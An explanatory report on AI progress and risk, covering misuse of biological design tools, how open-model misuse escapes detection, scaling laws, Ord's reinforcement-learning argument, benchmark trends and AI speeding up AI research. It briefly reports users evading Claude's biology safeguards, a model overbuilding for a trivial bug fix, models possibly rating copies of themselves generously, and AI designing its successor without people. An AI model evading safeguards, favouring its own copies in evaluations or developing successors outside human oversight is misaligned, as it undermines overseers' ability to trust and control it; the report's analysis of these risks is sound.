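Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 23% of the best-performing biological design tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open. They also report that only 3% of 375 tools have any safeguards.

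The first two figures come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which assessed 57 leading tools. It found that 13 had high potential for misuse, and 8 of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open. The decimal is too precise for so small a sample, since one more open tool would have raised the share to 69%. The 3% comes from a separate survey by Epoch AI and amounts to about 11 tools.

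The 375 tools include many that pose little danger, and some, such as a program that predicts how a harmless enzyme folds, may not need safeguards. People who quote the three figures together can therefore give the misleading impression that 97% of dangerous tools are unprotected. The more worrying finding is that at least eight of the most capable tools have high potential for misuse and are fully open.

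Academic scientists build many of these tools and publish them so that others can check and extend the work. Safeguards designed for chatbots are also hard to apply to them. A chatbot can sometimes recognise a harmful purpose from the wording of a request, but a design tool may receive only a protein sequence. Filtering the training data is more promising, though it could make the tools less useful for medical research.

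AI agents are beginning to operate these tools for users, and an agent built on an open model could do so without any company watching.

### What recorded cases of misuse can and can't show

Nearly all the well-documented cases of misuse involve closed models. In 2026, Anthropic described scientists who hid their location to get help with sensitive biology, and security services that used Claude for surveillance. A defender of open models could point out that keeping the weights private did not prevent either case.

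But Anthropic knew about these cases only because the users' requests passed through its service. When someone misuses a downloaded model, the developer has no record of their requests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misuse closed models 40 times in a year and the developers discover half the cases. People misuse open models 400 times, and one case in a hundred is discovered. The public record would then contain 20 cases with closed models and 4 with open ones, although open models were misused ten times as often. If the true number for open models were 40 or 4,000, the public record might look only slightly different, because researchers don't know what share of cases they are missing.

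Closed models also have less of an advantage in practice than in theory, because developers can only stop misuse they recognise, and Claude's safeguards missed a lot of it in the biological cases.

Keeping the most capable models closed, one of the countermeasures in the 2025 epidemic survey, protects against a particular ability only until an open model acquires it. At the current pace that takes months, unless developers decide not to publish models with that ability or manage to leave the ability out.

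## Why do some experts expect gains from scaling to slow?

How dangerous the next open model will be depends partly on how fast AI improves, and some experts expect improvement to slow as developers run out of ways to scale. They make three claims that people often confuse. The first is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, will yield smaller gains. The second is that AI's abilities as a whole will improve more slowly. The third is that scaling alone will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work a person can. The claim about pretraining has the best support, but it doesn't imply either of the others.

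### What a scaling law predicts

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its computing power. The error is usually the *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the results:

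loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words could sensibly come next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times as much computation.

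The first row of this table describes Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings. The last column uses a later correction of the formula:

| Parameters | Tokens of text | Relative computing power | Loss, 2022 formula | Loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
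| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

By the 2022 formula, the first hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06. Each increase removes about half of the remaining distance to 1.69, the lowest loss the formula allows. At the starting loss of 1.94, predicting the next token is as uncertain, on average, as picking from 6.9 equally likely tokens. The two increases reduce that number to 6.1 and then 5.8, and no model could get it below 5.4.

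Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the 2022 formula fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the exponents too much, and its fitting software had stopped before finding the best answer, as one of the team's lead members later confirmed. The corrected formula is 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366. It puts Chinchilla 0.16 above the best possible loss, compared with 0.25 in the original, leaving less room for improvement.

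Besiroglu and colleagues found that developers should still use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's team had done with Chinchilla, whereas the faulty formula implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes as computing budgets grow because the penalties for limited model size and limited training text shrink at nearly the same rate.

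Both formulas are less certain for very large models. The model in the last row of the table has over 400 times as many parameters as any used to fit the formula, and 280 times as much training text.

### Why a small drop in loss can matter

Loss is only loosely related to usefulness, so the table does not settle whether gains will slow, even though each improvement is half the size of the last and takes a hundred times as much computing power. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as an earlier model called Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on much less text. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 worse than Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects.

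The last step in the table also lowers loss by about 0.06, so it could make models noticeably more capable. It might also change very little, since nobody has a reliable formula for predicting a model's exam scores from its loss, let alone how well it will do useful work.

Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher because of a better training method, not more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the improvement was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much computing power, depending on the size of the model. A scaling law describes the results of scaling up one training method, but researchers keep finding better methods.

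Returns were already shrinking in this sense during the years when AI improved fastest, but developers made up for it by multiplying their computing power. At the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio and colleagues reported, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. If computing power only doubled each year, the same increase would take more than six and a half years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that steady gains have come from exponentially increasing inputs, and that this increase can't continue forever. The arguments about text, electricity, chips and money are about when that growth will end.

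### The supply of text

The largest model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 trillion words. That is the length of a billion books of 100,000 words each, far more than people have ever published. Web pages provide most training text, but many of them are repetitive or badly written.

Developers may want even more text than the table suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it costs less to run.

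The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of a shortage of text. Suppose a developer has 14 trillion tokens, can't find any more, and makes the model ten times larger anyway. The loss falls from 1.81 to 1.79, whereas it would have fallen to 1.75 with ten times more text as well. Even an infinitely large model would not get below 1.78 without more text. Under the corrected formula, the larger model alone achieves about half of the possible improvement rather than a third.

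The main reply is that better text can partly replace more text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which models trained on higher-quality data needed fewer tokens per parameter. The amount of text needed also depends on the dataset and on how researchers estimate it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the same computing budget, Hoffmann's team got an ideal model size of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and method and 73 billion with another.

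Developers can also train on text written by other models, images and video, and reinforcement learning needs little new human writing when a program scores the attempts. These are good reasons to doubt that a lack of text will stop AI's progress. But pretraining on human writing does seem to have limited room left to grow, and these alternatives do little to change that.

### Chips, electricity and public opposition

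The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nearly all of it depends on chips from a single manufacturer in Taiwan, so an earthquake or military conflict there could interrupt the growth.

The third report by the expert panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026, warned that investment in chips and data centres was straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Local opposition is another obstacle. Earlier that month, American voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

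Bengio and colleagues thought exponential growth in computing power was technically possible until about 2030. Even if computing power keeps growing fivefold a year until then, there is time for only one more hundredfold increase. Voters would also have to accept the data centres, and investors would have to pay for them.

### Whether AI can pay for more scaling

If a training run costs $100 million, a run with a hundred times the computing power would cost $10 billion at constant prices, and another hundredfold increase would bring the cost to $1 trillion. Chips keep getting cheaper for the same work, which reduces these sums, but few companies could pay for the second run, and perhaps none could pay for the third out of its own profits.

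The AI100 panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, although Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025. If investors lost patience, growth in computing power could slow well before developers ran out of electricity.

Stanford HAI reports that AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, but so is their spending. Google alone put more than $150 billion into capital investment in 2025. Stanford HAI also estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, 54% more than a year earlier. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so companies might be able to charge more, but the value that users keep doesn't help companies pay for data centres.

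The case for scaling also depends on how many customers need a better model. In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel asks when the improvement from scaling will stop justifying its exponentially rising cost. He retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple display bug. The model built a whole system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. A weaker model could have done the same job for less. However, the customers most likely to pay for scaling are those whose problems existing models can't solve, and we can learn little about them from a display bug.

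### Toby Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

As pretraining became harder to scale, developers turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models think for longer before they answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argued in November 2025 that developers had nearly exhausted the gains that reinforcement learning could provide with little computing power. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how o1's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changes as computing power increases.

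When OpenAI gave the model 100 times as much computing power for thinking, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in training helped about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, Ord calculated that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart fits this estimate, showing scores for o1 and its successor o3 rising from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

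Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, and earlier research suggests that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, matching a step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. Ord notes that xAI trained its Grok 4 model on 200,000 chips. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of that size and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

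Scaling up reinforcement learning looked like an efficient way to improve models at first because it started from so little computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% of the amount used for pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase means the whole training run needs 5.5 times as much computing power. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

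Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies directly to Ord. It agrees that longer thinking is often a more efficient way to solve a problem than more training, but warns that Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. This criticism is only partly fair, because Ord had found a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers. The more serious objection is that better methods can make reinforcement learning more efficient. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one as computing power increased.

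Ord's largest numbers are very sensitive to that rate. If each tenfold increase in training became twice as useful, a model would need half as many of them:

| To match the gain from | More reinforcement learning needed, by Ord's estimate | If each tenfold increase helped twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times more thinking | 10 times | 3 times |
| 100 times more thinking | 10,000 times | 100 times |
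| 100 times more pretraining | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years and a millionfold increase almost nine. So a single improvement in method could make a hopeless project feasible, though still expensive. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they have made such an improvement with their largest models.

Public research on better methods is still narrow. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers used small training runs to predict the performance level at which further reinforcement learning would stop helping. They tested this on one set of maths problems, mostly with a single 8-billion-parameter model. The approach could help developers avoid wasting money, but it assumes that each training recipe has a performance ceiling.

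If Ord is right, developers will mainly have to improve models by letting them think for longer. They pay for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model, and 30 times more thinking makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. This is a convincing reason to think high prices for any one ability won't last, but it doesn't show that developers will be able to afford the next ability, which is the subject of Ord's argument.

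The rapid progress of 2026 is also consistent with Ord's view, because he thought another tenfold or hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning might still bring "another jump or two" in reasoning.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

A model can set records on difficult problems and still be too unreliable for some everyday work. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times and estimated how often it would get all four variants right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers in total.

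The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter test. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

Some drop is inevitable when a single mistake in 16 answers counts as failure. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions.

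People sometimes get these questions wrong too. Four people each tried one question from every group, and all four were right on only 63% of them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed, and dropped those that most people failed. The results therefore show that surprising failures still exist, but they don't measure how often a user will meet one.

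The test results support Ord's view that more thinking time is no general substitute for a better model. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and extra thinking hardly helped with those. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used high rather than low effort, the share of maths and symbol-handling groups it got entirely right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but the share for vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

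But Claude Fable 5.2 got 62.4% of the vision groups entirely right, about twice as many as Fable 5.1. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of scaling from that of better data or methods, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability has stopped improving.

### Who expects what

The most widely quoted evidence of expert doubt is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part. The survey question covered all current AI approaches, not only the language models mentioned in that headline.

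The 76% may also be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. According to AAAI (2025), 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports 36% for another theme. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 170 researchers, who may have held stronger views on the subject than the other respondents.

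The survey is also fairly old for this field. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 researchers prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The panel thought that existing systems planned poorly over long periods, couldn't keep learning after training and lacked humanlike memory of events. Someone can believe that AGI requires solving these problems without expecting progress to slow, because researchers might solve them, or AI might become extremely capable even if they don't.

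The AI100 panel's view is more recent and more specific. Its 12 members, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years. They now see it running short of new, high-quality data while computing power becomes too expensive. Constantin reports that they expect developers to rely next on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. So the panel expects progress to continue, but from different sources. One of these, more time to reason, is itself a form of scaling because it takes more computing power.

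Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for his optimism, doubts only the most extreme forecasts, in which AI improves itself faster and faster until its abilities explode, as many people in the industry expect. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified example, if each improvement in AI leads to another a fifth as large, the later improvements fade out after adding a total of only 25% to the first. If the feedback were five times stronger, each improvement would lead to another of the same size, and the chain would never end.

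Naam says better data could change his estimate. He still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of nearly any other technology, so people who cite him as evidence that AI is about to stall have misread him.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, agrees in *Lossy self-improvement* that models are getting much better at the separate tasks involved in building AI. But he expects more of the work to be lost or repeated as developers assign more AI agents to a problem.

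The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, has shortened his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If AI can automate the search for better methods, limits on text and computing power will matter less, because developers will get more out of each chip and each page of text. This is the most important reply to the case for a slowdown, but it depends on AI speeding up its own development, a feedback effect that Naam considers too weak. Patel also accepts that existing models lack some basic ability to learn, which makes them less productive at work.

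Ege Erdil, who helped correct the 2022 formula, expects full automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is close to what Patel expects.

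## Have AI's gains slowed so far?

AI's measured gains have not slowed. On most standard measures, capability has grown faster since 2024 than before, even in periods when many people thought progress was stalling. The doubters were partly right about pretraining, which improved only slightly at OpenAI for almost three years. Most of the gains in those years came from reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again.

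### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting disappointing results from pretraining bigger models, and commentators soon wrote that AI was hitting a wall. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that each follow a different unstated rule, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. François Chollet, who devised the test, called o3's results a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

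Reports that AI progress had hit a wall had some basis. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model without the new reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one scale. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. Someone who judged AI by GPT-4.5 could reasonably have thought bigger models were a poor investment.

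Many people concluded that AI's gains had slowed when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, because it seemed only a little better than o3. But it scored 150, almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. That was 24 points above the original GPT-4, and users had already seen most of the gain in o1 and o3. When companies release a new model every few months, each step looks small even if the yearly pace hasn't changed.

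A short period without a new record can also mislead people. From early June to the end of August 2026, no model beat the 162.5 points scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the record fell more than two points behind the trend, but by mid-November it was six points ahead.

Some apparent plateaus come from the test itself. On the MMLU exam, OpenAI's scores rose only from 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023 to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93%. GPT-4.1 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch index, which includes harder tests.

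### What the main measures show

The Epoch index uses an arbitrary scale, which Epoch AI set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Models without reasoning training had been gaining 6 points a year.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on the index in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The trend predicted about 168 by then, so Fable 5.2 was some five months ahead of it. That doesn't prove that progress has sped up again, because Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that date ran from about 164 to 174. Even on the old trend, roughly one record in twenty would be this high. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", though OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined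 Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

These are the main results:

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 174 (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (November 2026) |
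| Time for the length of tasks AI can do to double | 7 months (original estimate) | About 4 months (June 2026) |

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest tier is meant to resemble research. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this tier 14 months after the tier's launch. That was more than 90 points above an earlier score. Epoch AI had revised the tier since its launch, so the two scores don't cover exactly the same problems, but the revision can hardly explain such a large rise. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated, which means it can't measure further progress.

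ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small interactive environments and leaves it to work out what to do. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments. Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can add about 30 points. The standard score better indicates how a model handles unfamiliar tasks without special help, while the adapted score is more relevant to what a skilled user could get out of it. With either set-up, the rise took only eight months.

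METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. When METR updated its estimates in early 2026, the length was doubling every three and a half months among recent models, or growing about tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The Searchless Journal's *Anthropic's Data Shows AI Is Now Building AI 8x Faster* reports that in June, Anthropic put the doubling time at four months and said that Claude could handle tasks of 16 hours or more. The forum post also described a possible return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Anthropic's June figure doesn't show that slowdown, but it is too early to rule one out for the second half of the year.

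Practice on similar problems might explain a model's high benchmark scores, but it is harder to explain away a proof of something nobody had proved before. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in early November 2026, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. In the same month, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the achievement was the proof's speed and checkability.

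In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined: its own index, METR's task lengths and a collection of mathematics tests. It also found that reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Companies train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming, so these measures overlap, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

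### Better scores from similar pretraining

New figures from OpenAI and Anthropic help explain where the gains came from. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using it to agree on limits for AI development. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

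In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. After "I really like", the model gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate" and drop the minus sign. They do the same for each token in a large amount of text and average the results. If a model always gave the correct token a 40% chance, its loss would be 0.92. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, and code tends to be more predictable than ordinary writing, so these figures can't be compared with the losses in the scaling-law formulas.

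The losses in this table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch AI's with many internal tests added, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, as hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, points out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
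| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting code. The probability they typically gave the right token differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index and 18 points higher on Epoch AI's. GPT-4.5 reduced the loss, a measure of prediction error, 14 times as much as o3 did, but scored only 9 or 10 points higher than GPT-4o, depending on the index. Better pretraining still helped, but training a model to reason helped about twice as much.

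Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released the model in April 2025, it reported a roughly tenfold increase in both the computing power for this training and the amount of thinking the model did, and said that performance was still rising.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index, a gain of 10 points in the eight months between the first release in June 2024 and the last in February 2025. Their scores rose about as fast as the whole frontier's have since, even though pretraining contributed almost nothing.

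Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests a more even split, with roughly half of the progress in open-weight models coming from outside pretraining. It estimates that, with pretraining loss held constant, open reasoning models gained points on the Epoch index 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

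Some of the gains are also slow and expensive to use. Fable 5.2 got the top score on a different index, from Artificial Analysis, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median model (O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). This fits Ord's prediction that developers would have to rely on models thinking for longer and longer. But Fable 5.2 costs less per token than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30% faster.

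### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

Researchers looking at the same numbers disagree about whether pretraining ever stalled. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Raschka says pretraining never plateaued and was just "boring" compared with reinforcement learning.

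Mowshowitz's account better fits the OpenAI models that most people used. Their progress plateaued, with o3's loss still at 0.902 two years after GPT-4. But GPT-4.5's lower loss shows that further progress was possible in early 2025, at least with a larger model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

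Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the 2026 rate, but more than three years at the earlier rate. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which loss, so the forecast about abilities is much less certain than the arithmetic.

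The curve may hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were, say, 5% longer, a model that predicted the same code equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, 0.96 instead of 0.91. This would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, since both came after the change.

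Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. That data also consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI put more code into its recent training, the loss could have fallen faster on this test than on ordinary text.

Anthropic's figures offer some independent support. Its loss has also fallen over time, and an unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three powerful internal models", 2026). Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

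### Better methods and more chips

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, including some that were the best in the world at the time. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer and that people usually overestimate the number.

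Training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The limit McCandlish gives is about 170 times that. If computing power had grown fivefold a year since Chinchilla, it would have increased more than a thousandfold by late 2026.

This weakens the argument that shortages of chips, electricity and text will soon stop progress, because it suggests that developers have been getting much more out of each training run. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test new methods. Kaplan's evidence concerns one company, so other developers may have depended more on larger training runs.

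The supply of chips is still growing quickly, but more slowly than before. The computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart and colleagues. They think the latest signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

If better methods are the main source of progress, it matters whether AI can find them. OpenAI gave its agents real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimates that they completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, November 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

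Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's methods. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact share. Even the increase could be partly an artefact if the models tend to rate work by copies of themselves generously.

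Doing a quarter of the work also doesn't necessarily make research a quarter faster. By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing the code had become the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole project is only about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

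Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it would be enough for researchers to work about five times as fast. Redwood doubts that the fourfold gain in the title is real. If it is, AI was already close to doubling the pace of progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from doing so by Anthropic's.

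Experiments haven't settled how much AI affects people's productivity. In a METR trial, AI from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) later found that newer models speed them up, but also that the trial method no longer worked well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

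Outside evaluators have since assessed AI research and development at Anthropic, and Linford summarises their view as a doubling of the company's pace. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret that evidence. The conclusion still deserves more weight than a company's own account of itself.

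Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the extreme case, in which an AI designs its own successor without people. It says this isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that researchers may be unable to rule out such an explosion in AI capabilities or detect one in advance. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

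### High scores and ordinary work

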